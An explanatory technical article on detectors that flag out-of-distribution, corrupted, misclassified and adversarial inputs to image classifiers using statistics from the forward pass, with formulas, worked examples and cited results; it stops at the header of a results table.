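# Detecting bad inputs from a classifier's own forward pass: small trained detectors, their cost, data needs and limits

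## What these detectors are for and how they are judged

Anomaly detection from a classifier's forward pass is a family of methods for flagging inputs that a trained classifier will probably handle badly. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. In doing so, it computes thousands or millions of intermediate numbers, which most applications discard. These methods reduce them to a few numbers, which a second, much smaller model, called the detector, uses to decide whether to flag the input. A hospital might then send a flagged scan to a radiologist, and a factory might have someone inspect the part.

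### What a classifier computes

A forward pass is one run of a trained model on one input, from the first layer to the output scores. Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers and turns it into another list. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write the step for layer k as

f_k = W_k · g_(k−1) + b_k, then g_k = max(0, f_k).

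Here g_0 is the input, such as the pixel values of an image. Training fixes the weights W_k and the offsets b_k, so they are the same for every input. The second step, the ReLU function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in g_k is an activation, the output of one unit in the network.

The last layer has no ReLU step. It returns one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, split the network at this point into an encoder, which produces the final list of activations h, and a linear head, which computes the logits z = W · h + b. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

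p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)), for C classes.

If three classes have logits 5, 2 and 1, their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so softmax gives them probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Raising the first logit from 5 to 8 raises the probability of its class to 99.7%. Adding ten to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. People usually call that probability the classifier's confidence, though doing so causes many problems.

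### Four kinds of anomaly, and a confident answer to each

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. A photograph of a meerkat or a house number is out-of-distribution for this classifier, because the training data contained nothing of the kind and neither possible answer is right. A photograph of an ape in thick fog is corrupted, meaning that the image is degraded but still has a right answer. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a test set built from 15 such corruptions, including fog, motion blur, sensor noise and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. A misclassified input can be ordinary, such as a sharp photograph of a bear, much like thousands in the training data,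 that the classifier labels "ape".

The remaining kind is the adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered slightly and on purpose so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard example, and a radiology review, *Convolutional neural networks*, reprints it with its numbers. A network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When a faint pattern of noise is added, the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a human sees no difference between the two pictures.

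These kinds overlap. The altered panda is also a misclassified input. The foggy ape may well get the right label, and then it is debatable whether a detector should flag it. "Anomaly" here covers all four kinds, and "clean data" means ordinary inputs like those the classifier was trained on.

Softmax has no entry for "none of these", so the ape–bear classifier has to divide 100% between ape and bear even when the input is a house number. An even split would signal low confidence, but it is rare because the exponential turns a modest gap between logits into a large gap between probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

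Hein and colleagues proved a stronger result for networks built from ReLU layers. Under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input x by a growing number α drives the top softmax probability towards 1. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input. As α grows, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the logits grow in proportion to α, each at its own rate, so the gap between the largest and the rest widens without limit. The result does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues conclude that methods which work on the classifier's output cannot identify these far-away inputs. That seems right for the softmax probabilities but less so for the raw logits, because their enormous size is itself a warning sign.

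With adversarial examples, the confidence is more a product of the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this using a single linear unit with n inputs and weights of average size m. Shifting every input by a tiny amount ε, in whichever direction raises the unit's output, increases that output by ε·m·n. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007 per pixel, the increase is 10.5, far more than most logit gaps. On handwritten digits, with a much larger shift of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, their attack fooled one network on 89.4% of images, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

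Newer networks still have this problem. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top probability above 0.99999 for its classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which vision transformers, a newer design, were better calibrated than older convolutional networks, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But when *SPOOF* (2025) searched for meaningless images that networks classify with confidence, a vision transformer was the easiest network to fool. These findings are compatible because a network can be well calibrated on photographs and still be far too confident on meaningless images.

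The confidence score is still useful. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel had an average confidence of 80% on the test images it got wrong and 72% on photographs of scenes unlike its training data. Both figures are far too high as measures of certainty, but they are lower than the classifier's typical confidence when it is right, and a detector can use that difference.

### A small model on top of a large one

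One remedy is to retrain the classifier. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes the widely adopted method of showing the network stand-in foreign inputs during training and penalising confidence on them. Detectors that use the forward pass leave the classifier unchanged. To build one, a developer runs the classifier on a set of clean inputs and a set of anomalies, computes a short list of numbers from each forward pass (the statistic vector, s), and trains the detector to tell the two sets apart. For a new input, the system runs the classifier as usual, computes s and uses the detector to decide whether the input is anomalous.

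In the simplest version, s holds one number and the only thing to train is a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the highest softmax probability and treated low values as suspect. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and notes that their score was still not trivial to beat five years later.

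With several numbers the usual detector is a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·s + b))).

Here w·s is the sum of the statistics, each multiplied by its weight, b is a constant offset, and p is the estimated probability that the input is an anomaly. Raising statistic j by one unit, with the others fixed, multiplies the odds p/(1−p) by exp(w_j). High values of a statistic therefore suggest an anomaly if its weight is positive, and low values do if its weight is negative. A statistic with a weight near zero has little effect on p. Weights can be compared only if the statistics share a scale.

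Suppose s holds the top probability and a measure of how far the activations are from their usual values, with weights −3 and 1.5 and an offset of −1. An input with top probability 0.99 and distance 0.5 gets w·s + b = −3.22, so p is about 0.04. A second input has the same top probability, so confidence alone can't distinguish it from the first, but its distance of 4 raises the sum to 2.03 and p to about 0.88.

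The alternative is a raw-sample detector, which reads the input itself. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and no single pixel reveals much, so the detector has to learn its own features and tends to become a neural network, with all the computation that requires. A logistic regression on ten statistics has only eleven parameters, but because it depends on the classifier, it cannot distinguish two inputs that produce the same statistics, however different they look as pictures. For plain misclassifications, this dependence is arguably a help, since one network may classify a bear photograph correctly and another may get it wrong, and the pixels alone don't show which network is in use.

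### Scoring a detector

The detector returns p and raises an alarm when p exceeds a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of anomalies it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but also produces more false alarms, so either rate means little without the other.

AUROC summarizes the trade-off in one number, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random clean input. If three anomalies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and three clean inputs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the anomaly scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score clean inputs higher than anomalies.

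Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because anomalies are usually rare. If 1 input in 10,000 is an anomaly, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time. At that rate, even a detector that works can raise mostly false alarms. In a million inputs, one that catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs would catch 95 of the 100 anomalies and flag 49,995 of the 999,900 clean inputs. About 0.2% of its 50,090 alarms would be right. For half of the alarms to be right at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.01%.

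AUROC does not register any of this, since it compares one anomaly with one clean input whatever their numbers in the world. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are right and recall is another name for the detection rate. For errors on handwritten digits their score had an AUROC of 97% and a precision–recall area of only 48%. (Guessing would have given 1.7%, the error rate of the classifier.)

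Rarity also distorts the p of a logistic regression. If half of the training examples were anomalies, a p of 0.88 means odds of roughly 7.6 to 1 that an input from that mixture is an anomaly. Where only 1 input in 10,000 is an anomaly, the same statistic vector gives a probability of about 0.08%. The inputs keep the same order, so the detector may still be good, but its p must be corrected for the mixture before it can be read as a probability.

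### Why the kinds of anomaly are separate tasks

Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as two problems, and covered adversarial examples in a separate paper. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* that researchers still often study the three separately, although the classifier's answer is unreliable in every case. Jaeger and colleagues counted four research fields with the stated goal of catching classifier failures, each with its own metrics and baselines.

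Some of this is historical, but the tasks do differ. Error detection separates clean inputs the classifier got right from those it got wrong. Out-of-distribution detection separates foreign inputs from clean ones, and counts a clean image as normal even when the classifier gets it wrong. Jaeger and colleagues object that this test rewards a detector for letting ordinary errors through, when the stated purpose was to stop errors. Base rates also differ, and ordinary errors can be fairly common. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of clean inputs, and its detector catches 95% of those errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct classifications, as in the earlier example, half of the alarms would be right.

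Unlike ordinary corrupted inputs, adversarial examples come from an opponent. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as average accuracy over the corruptions that occur in practice, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst small change that anybody can find. A detector's average performance over a fixed collection of attacks is weak evidence of its performance in the worst case.

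Low values of a statistic can indicate one kind of bad input while high values indicate another. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested the top softmax probability on 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers, with three training runs of each, and treated low values as the sign of an anomaly. AUROC was 0.92 for the classifiers' own errors and 0.89 for house-number photographs. For adversarial images it was 0.37 under the weakest attack and 0.02 under the strongest, where an attacked image had higher confidence than a clean one about 98% of the time. The attack made the classifier very confident in the wrong class, without taking any detector into account. A logistic regression on this probability alone would learn a negative weight if trained on errors and a positive weight if trained on attacked images, and either version would do worse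 than chance on the other task.

Results can conflict even without an attacker. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same network twice on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in a hundred classes. They used standard training once and CutMix, which pastes patches of training images into one another, the other time. The CutMix version was better at rejecting handwritten digits as foreign but worse at separating its own errors from its correct predictions. Jaeger and colleagues would settle such cases with a single measure based on whether the classifier was wrong. Li and colleagues doubt that one score can do both jobs. They propose two scores, each with its own threshold, so that the system accepts a prediction only if the input looks familiar and the answer looks right. Their summary measure takes the best result over all pairs of thresholds,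 so adding a second score cannot lower it, and only the size of the gain is informative. The gain was notable when the foreign images looked nothing like the training data but marginal when they resembled it.

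## From one forward pass to a trained detector

Most published methods follow much the same steps to fit a detector. They differ far more in the statistics they use, which largely determine which anomalies the detector can find.

### Fitting the detector

Most versions need a set of anomalies as well as clean inputs, and the source of the anomalies depends on the task. Photographs from another dataset can serve as out-of-distribution inputs, and an attack program can turn clean images into adversarial ones. The developer can find misclassified inputs in existing data by comparing the classifier's answers with the correct ones. Capelli and colleagues collected every training image that their network got wrong and an equal number that it got right.

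In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) give pseudocode for training a detector of adversarial examples. They start with the test images that the classifier gets right, set a fifth aside for evaluation and divide the rest into batches of 100. For each batch they make an attacked copy and a copy with random noise, and run all three versions through the classifier. Their code reduces each layer's output to one number, which gives one vector per image. Attacked images are labelled 1, and clean and noisy images are labelled 0. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 84.56% of the 10,000 test images, which leaves about 6,800 images for training the detector. With three versions of each, that makes about 20,000 labelled vectors, a third of them from attacked images. Because they split the images before attacking them, an image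 and its attacked copy are always in the same set.

The noisy copies come from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017). Without them, a detector could do well by flagging any disturbance, including camera grain. Feinman and colleagues matched the noise to the attack. For attacks that shift every pixel a little, they added random noise of the same average size. For attacks that change a few pixels drastically, they set the same number of random pixels to their lowest or highest value. They attacked only images that the classifier got right, because they reasoned that nobody would alter an image it already gets wrong. Neither training set therefore contains natural errors, so a detector fitted to it can't learn what they look like.

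Statistics come on very different scales, so Feinman and colleagues standardised them first. From each statistic they subtracted its mean over the training vectors, and then they divided by its standard deviation. Logistic regression next chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimise

−Σ_i [ y_i · log p_i + (1 − y_i) · log(1 − p_i) ],

where y_i is the label of training vector i and p_i is the detector's estimate for it. The slope of this sum with respect to the weight w_j is Σ_i (p_i − y_i) · s_ij, where s_ij is the value of statistic j in vector i. If an anomaly has a high value of a statistic and p is still too low, it pulls that weight up, and a clean input with a high value and too high a p pulls it down. Training ends where these pulls balance.

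Setting the threshold requires only clean data. To flag 5% of clean inputs, the developer can take 1,000 clean inputs that were not used in fitting and set the threshold at the 950th-lowest value of p, which leaves 50 inputs above it. This gives roughly the intended false-positive rate on similar inputs however common anomalies were in the training mixture, so p needs no correction for this purpose. Very low rates require far more data. At a rate of 0.01%, even 10,000 clean inputs leave only one above the threshold, so the threshold's exact position depends mostly on chance.

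Capelli and colleagues set their threshold so that 95% of correctly classified clean inputs pass. (Like many authors in this field they count clean inputs as the positives, so their "false positive" is an anomaly that slips through.)

### Statistics from the output

The statistics that take the least extra compute come from the logits z_1 to z_C, which the classifier already computes. The table gives the usual formulas and their values for three invented sets of logits. In the formulas, z_(1) and z_(2) are the highest and second-highest logits.

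| Statistic | Formula | Logits 5, 2, 1 | Logits 15, 12, 11 | Logits 5, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max p_c | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.909 |
| Margin | z_(1) − z_(2) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Entropy | −Σ p_c · log p_c | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Maximum logit | z_(1) | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Energy | log Σ exp(z_c) | 5.07 | 15.07 | 5.09 |

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum of log C, here 1.10, when all classes are equally likely. It is the only statistic in the table where a high value indicates doubt. The margin depends on only two classes, so it stays at 3 when the third logit rises. Adding ten to every logit changes only the maximum logit and the energy, because they depend on the overall size of the logits.

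Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, rewrite two of these formulas to show how they are related:

exp(energy) = exp(z_(1)) + Σ_others exp(z_c)

log(maximum softmax probability) = z_(1) − log Σ_all exp(z_c)

The energy and the softmax probability both depend on the highest logit, but the other logits raise the energy and lower the softmax probability. The formulas give no reason to prefer either effect. When Shijo and colleagues tested these scores on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the softmax probability worked best for one network, the energy for another and the maximum logit for a third.

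That is a good reason to fit the weights to the network in use. Shijo and colleagues do this in a restricted way. They sort the logits of each image by size, so that "the 190th-highest logit" means the same thing whichever class it belongs to, and standardise each rank. Their score is the highest logit plus an average of selected other ranks, each with a sign of +1 or −1:

score = z'_(1) + (1/|M|) · Σ_(i in M) a_i · z'_(i).

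Here z' is a standardised logit, M is the set of selected ranks and a_i is the sign of rank i. A logistic regression on the sorted logits would use a similar formula with unrestricted weights.

### Compressing the activations

An ImageNet classifier has a thousand logits, but Capelli and colleagues note that a modern network's activations easily exceed a million numbers. Any detector that uses the activations has to compress them first.

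In a convolutional network, each layer applies a set of small filters at every position of the image. One filter yields a grid of activations, called a channel, with high values wherever the image matches the filter. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replace every channel by its mean:

a_f = (1 / (H · W)) · Σ_(i,j) g_f(i, j),

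where g_f(i, j) is the activation of channel f at position (i, j) of a grid with H rows and W columns. A layer with 512 channels on a 7 by 7 grid has 25,088 activations, and pooling reduces them to 512. It also removes all information about position. A channel with one activation of 49 and 48 zeros has a mean of 1, and so does a channel in which every activation is 1. Adding the maximum or the standard deviation of each channel would tell these two cases apart, at the price of a longer vector.

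A developer can feed the pooled means directly into a logistic regression, but with 512 means from each of several layers, the regression has thousands of weights and is no longer very small. Most published detectors reduce the means further, to one distance per layer. A developer can also average over random groups of neurons instead of channels, which is mainly of interest as a defense against attackers.

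Quantisation is a cruder form of compression. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes SafetyNet, a detector that rounds each activation of a ReLU layer to one of a few levels and trains on the resulting code. The detector is a support vector machine, which can learn a curved boundary rather than the straight one that logistic regression learns. Because rounding makes the code change in jumps, it is harder for an attacker to reach a particular code by changing the input in small steps.

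### Distance from clean data

Feinman and colleagues start from a geometric picture. The activations of clean images of one class lie close to a thin surface in the space of all possible activations, and an attack pushes an image across the boundary to another class without necessarily placing it on that class's surface. They therefore measure how many training images of the predicted class lie near the new input, using the last hidden layer:

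K(x) = Σ_i exp(−‖h(x) − h(x_i)‖² / σ²).

Here h(x) is the list of activations for the new input, the x_i are the training images of the predicted class, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance. A training image at distance σ adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at 3σ adds about 0.0001, so K is a soft count of the neighbours within about σ. If σ is too small, even clean inputs appear to have no neighbours, and if it is too large, every input appears to have many. The right value varies by dataset. Ma and colleagues tuned it for a comparison and got 3.79 for handwritten digits, 1.0 for house numbers and 0.26 for CIFAR-10.

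Feinman and colleagues also followed a few handwritten digits through an attack that works in many small steps. The density for the correct class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the prediction changed. They expected an attacked image to move towards the wrong class's surface but not onto it. Density alone may miss an image that gets very close, so they added a second statistic based on repeated runs of the classifier.

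Kernel density requires the activations of the whole training set. Lee and colleagues store a summary instead, consisting of a mean μ_c for each class c and a single covariance matrix V that all classes share. The covariance matrix records how much each activation varies around its class mean and how the activations vary together. The statistic is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

D(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ · V⁻¹ · (h(x) − μ_c).

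If two unrelated activations have variances of 4 and 0.25, a shift of 2 in the first adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance, while the same shift in the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16. Straight-line distance would be the same for both shifts, although the second is four standard deviations and hardly ever occurs in clean data.

Lee and colleagues derive this choice from the softmax layer. Suppose that the activations of each class follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution around μ_c with the shared covariance V. Up to a constant, the log of the density for class c is then

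−½ · hᵀV⁻¹h + μ_cᵀV⁻¹h − ½ · μ_cᵀV⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels from the class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in h, like the logits of an ordinary classifier. The Mahalanobis distance keeps the cancelled term, which grows as h moves away from the origin in any direction. This helps explain how an input can have normal softmax probabilities and still be far from every class.

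Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, but a good softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian classes, because it can also work well on activations that are not Gaussian. Lee and colleagues claim only that the activations might be Gaussian within each class. In support, they show that assigning each image to its nearest class mean is about as accurate as using the classifier's own output. This is decent evidence that the class means are well placed, but much weaker evidence about the edges of the distribution, where anomalies lie.

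The same calculation works at any layer, using that layer's own means and covariance. Lee and colleagues compute one distance at the end of each block of layers and combine the distances with logistic regression. The regression assigns weights near zero to layers that separate clean inputs from anomalies poorly. Earlier layers often did better than the last one, so their distances add useful information.

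Ma and colleagues object that two points can have the same density in different surroundings. In one of their illustrations, a normal and an adversarial point each have 50 neighbours at an average distance of 0.19, and their kernel densities are equal. Local intrinsic dimensionality separates them by measuring how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. When points are spread evenly, doubling the radius around one of them takes in four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid block, so the growth rate indicates the number of dimensions in which the neighbours spread out. In the illustration, local intrinsic dimensionality is about 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

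The estimate uses only the distances r_1 to r_k from the new input to its k nearest neighbours, with r_k the largest:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ_i log(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹.

If four neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logs of the ratios average −0.59 and the estimate is 1.7. If they lie at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the logs average −0.12 and the estimate is 8.5. A high value means that the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. Multiplying every distance by ten doesn't change the estimate, because it depends only on ratios, so it carries different information from a density.

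Ma and colleagues expect high values for adversarial examples because an attack can change every pixel, including in combinations that never occur in natural images. The altered image lands just off the surface of clean data, and its nearest neighbours probably come from several classes. They search for these neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean images, with k set to 20 or 30. They admit that estimates from so few points are unstable, but found the difference large enough for the detector to pick up. Their CIFAR-10 network has 26 layers, counting every operation from the input to the softmax, so the statistic vector has 26 entries.

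### Agreement between layers

Distances describe each layer separately. But an attacked image may look like its true class in the early layers and like the wrong class in the late ones, and some detectors check for this inconsistency. Capelli and colleagues do this with MACS (Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring).

The method first compresses the input of each chosen layer. Write that layer as y = A · x, where A contains the weights and the offsets and x is the layer's input with a 1 appended. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits A into directions ordered by how strongly the layer amplifies them:

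A = P · Σ · Qᵀ, and then v = Q'ᵀ · x.

In this factorisation, Σ is a matrix of amplification factors, and Q' holds the first κ columns of Q. The short vector v, called the corevector, records how much of the input lies along each of the κ directions that the weights amplify most. Capelli and colleagues show that, for random inputs with equal variance in all directions, no other choice of κ directions preserves the layer's output better on average. Real activations hardly fit that assumption. Clean and anomalous inputs may also differ mainly along directions that the projection discards.

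The corevectors of the training images then go into a clustering algorithm, a Gaussian mixture model. For a new input it returns C membership values m_i, one for each cluster, which add up to 1. A table U records which share of each cluster's training images carries each class label, and the product

g = U · m

is a probability for every class, computed from that layer alone. Suppose a cluster holds 80 training images, of which 60 are apes and 20 are bears. Its column in U is (0.75, 0.25). If another cluster has the column (0.10, 0.90) and a new image belongs half to each, then g = (0.425, 0.575), so at this layer the image resembles a bear slightly more than an ape.

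Placing the vectors g of all chosen layers side by side gives the classification-map G, with a row for each class and a column for each layer. For one of their networks on CIFAR-100 it has 100 rows and 13 columns. Capelli and colleagues also compute a typical map for each class, the proto-map P. They add up the maps of training images that the classifier labelled correctly and with high confidence, and rescale each column so that it sums to 1. The final score is the cosine similarity between the new map and the proto-map of the predicted class,

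score = Σ (P · G) / (‖P‖ · ‖G‖),

where the sum runs over the products of matching entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a low value suggests an anomaly.

An invented two-layer example shows the effect. The proto-map for "ape" has one column per layer, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1), with the value for ape first and bear second. A clean ape with columns (0.55, 0.45) and (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.998. An altered photograph of a bear, which the classifier calls an ape, has columns (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1). Its last layer matches the proto-map exactly, but the mismatch in the first layer lowers its score to 0.89.

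The middle step of this chain is weak because the memberships add up to 1 for every input. An image far from all clusters therefore still gets ordinary-looking memberships, much as softmax gives a house number ordinary-looking probabilities. MACS can catch such an image only if the maps are wrong for the predicted class.

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, check for consistency more directly. In their method, Layer Regression, a small neural network with two hidden layers learns to predict the classifier's last hidden activations from its early ones. The anomaly score is the squared prediction error,

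e(x) = ‖m(v(x)) − h(x)‖²,

with v(x) the selected early activations, m the small network and h(x) the activations that the classifier actually produced. An attack has to keep the change to the image small, so the early activations stay close to those of the original image and the prediction hardly moves. The late activations have to change a lot, because otherwise the classifier would still give the right answer. The gap between prediction and reality widens.

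Choosing the early layers involves a compromise. The attack barely changes the first layer, but predicting the end of a deep network from that layer is difficult. Prediction is easy from the second-to-last hidden layer, which the attack has already distorted. For ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, Mumcu and Yilmaz use the 5th, 8th and 13th layers of one type and keep a block of activations from each: 5 channels of 28 by 28, 50 channels of 7 by 7 and 10 channels of 14 by 14, or 8,330 numbers in total. Each block takes the first channels of its layer and, where the layer's grid is larger than the block, only the top left corner, so the compression needs no averaging or fitting.

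In 2024, Mumcu and Yilmaz presented a theorem that an attack changes the last layer more than the first. Their proof relied on the attacker's aim of changing the output as much as possible while changing the input only slightly. That aim is not enough to prove the theorem, because the last layer returns probabilities, none of which can change by more than 1, while first-layer activations have no such limit. In *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (2025), they call the same claim a conjecture. They also report that, for one network and one attack, the last hidden layer changed more than the first layer relative to the size of the activations. The method doesn't depend on the theorem, but the claim that it works against any attack has less support than the first version suggested.

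### Versions that need more than one run

All the formulas so far need one forward pass on the new input, plus any values the developer has stored from clean data. Several published detectors need more runs.

The second statistic of Feinman and colleagues uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Classifiers normally use all their units once training is over. Feinman and colleagues leave dropout on and run the classifier 50 times on the same image, so that each run uses a different random part of the network. For each class c they compute the variance of its probability over the T = 50 runs,

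U_c(x) = (1/T) · Σ_t p_(c,t)² − [ (1/T) · Σ_t p_(c,t) ]²,

and average it over the classes. If the probabilities for one class in four runs were 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the variance would be zero, and for 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 it would be about 0.09. A high variance means that the answer depends on which units happen to be active.

This statistic exists only for networks with dropout, and *Adversarial Examples* counts that as a drastic limitation because newer networks used other techniques. When Lee and colleagues compared their detector with that of Feinman and colleagues, they replaced the statistic with the maximum softmax probability. This saves 50 runs, but it means they compared their detector with an altered version of the older method.

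The detector of Lee and colleagues has an optional extra step of its own. It shifts each pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that brings the activations closer to the nearest class mean:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇_x D(x)).

The gradient ∇_x D gives the effect of each pixel on the distance. Computing it requires a backward pass through the network, as in training, and a second forward pass then gives the distance for x'. The published algorithm repeats both passes for every layer it uses. The step helped to separate clean from foreign images, but in one of the paper's tests a detector that combined several layers still reached an AUROC of 98.4% without it, compared with 99.1% with it.

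Feature Squeezing, which Capelli and colleagues include in their experiments for comparison, runs the classifier on the image and on filtered copies of it, then compares the outputs. MACS and Layer Regression don't need repeated runs or gradients.

### Labelled anomalies or clean data alone

Kernel density, Mahalanobis distance and local intrinsic dimensionality all compare a new input with clean data, so computing them requires no anomalies. A developer who uses a single statistic can also set the threshold on clean inputs alone. A developer who combines several statistics with a logistic regression needs anomalies to fit the weights. Lee and colleagues fit theirs on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images from the foreign dataset used in the test. Developers may also use anomalies earlier, to tune the statistics. Ma and colleagues chose σ and k by how well the resulting detectors caught attacked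 images.

A developer rarely knows in advance which anomalies will turn up, so Lee and colleagues fitted the regression on clean images and adversarial copies of them, made with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and then used it on foreign images. Capelli and colleagues tested two versions of the Mahalanobis detector, an "aware" one fitted on the kind of anomaly it would face and an "unaware" one fitted on other kinds. In some cases the unaware version did far worse. Shijo and colleagues create artificial anomalies, half of them equal blends of two training images from different classes and half of them artificial activations from the sparse edge of the clean data. Their method needs no real anomalies, but it assumes that real ones resemble the artificial ones.

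MACS and Layer Regression use only clean data for fitting. MACS also needs the class labels of the training images, and Capelli and colleagues choose κ and the number of clusters so that the true class is among the three highest entries of g as often as possible. For Layer Regression on ImageNet, Mumcu and Yilmaz used 40,000 clean images. Their threshold is a percentile of the prediction errors on clean training data. If the small network was trained on these same images, its errors on new clean images will probably be somewhat larger, and the real false-positive rate will be higher than intended.

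The network's weights were trained only on clean data, but adversarial examples had some influence on the choice of layers. For one vision transformer, Mumcu and Yilmaz compared four choices of early layers on CIFAR-100 by their AUROC against two attacks, then reported their results for that transformer using the best-scoring choice.

Fitting on clean data alone also means deciding in advance whether high or low values of a statistic are suspicious. Feinman and colleagues expected dropout variance to rise under attack, and it usually did. But one attack keeps altering the image well past the point where the classifier changes its answer, and on CIFAR-10 only 4% of the images it produced had a higher variance than the originals. A threshold that flags high variance would miss nearly all of these. A regression trained on such images could give variance a negative weight, but it would then do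 badly on attacks that raise the variance, unless other statistics made up for it.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A detector uses three statistics, the margin between the two highest logits and the distances from clean data at layers 5 and 9, and training has given it

w = (−0.8, 0.5, 1.2) and b = −3.

A clean photograph has the statistic vector (4.0, 1.0, 1.1), so

w·s + b = −3.2 + 0.5 + 1.32 − 3 = −4.38, and p is about 0.01.

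An attacker alters the photograph so that the classifier gives a wrong answer with the same margin as before. The distance at layer 5 hardly changes, but the distance at layer 9 rises sharply. For the vector (4.0, 1.3, 5.0),

w·s + b = −3.2 + 0.65 + 6.0 − 3 = 0.45, and p is about 0.61.

The sum has risen by 4.83, with 4.68 from layer 9 and 0.15 from layer 5. The odds of an anomaly are about 125 times higher, although the margin has not changed.

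Suppose 95% of held-out clean inputs have a p below 0.30, and the developer uses 0.30 as the threshold. The detector flags the altered photograph and passes the original. It also flags a clean but ambiguous photograph with the vector (0.2, 1.5, 1.8), for which p is about 0.44. That flag is a false alarm unless the detector is meant to catch errors and the classifier mislabelled the photograph.

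## Experiments on detection accuracy, with familiar and with new anomalies

Most published accuracy figures come from fitting a detector on clean inputs and a collection of anomalies, then measuring its AUROC on fresh inputs from the same two sources. A detector in use will also receive kinds of anomalies that were not in the collection. Some experiments imitate this by fitting the detector on one kind of anomaly and testing it on another. The loss of accuracy ranges from almost nothing to a complete reversal, in which the detector ranks clean inputs as more anomalous than the anomalies.

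### Attacked images in 2018

Ma and colleagues tested local intrinsic dimensionality on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, using five attacks. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues shifts every pixel once. Two versions of the Basic Iterative Method repeat that step with smaller shifts, one until the label changes and the other for a fixed 50 steps. The saliency-map attack changes a few pixels by a large amount, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that gives a wrong label.

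When the anomalies for fitting and testing came from the same attack, dimensionality had a higher AUROC than kernel density, dropout variance or the two combined in all 15 pairings of dataset and attack. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from less than 0.002 to about 0.14.

Ma and colleagues then fitted detectors on the one-step attack alone and tested them on the others. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10:

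| Attack in the test | Dimensionality, fitted on the same attack | Dimensionality, fitted on the one-step attack | Dropout variance, fitted on the same attack | Dropout variance, fitted on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
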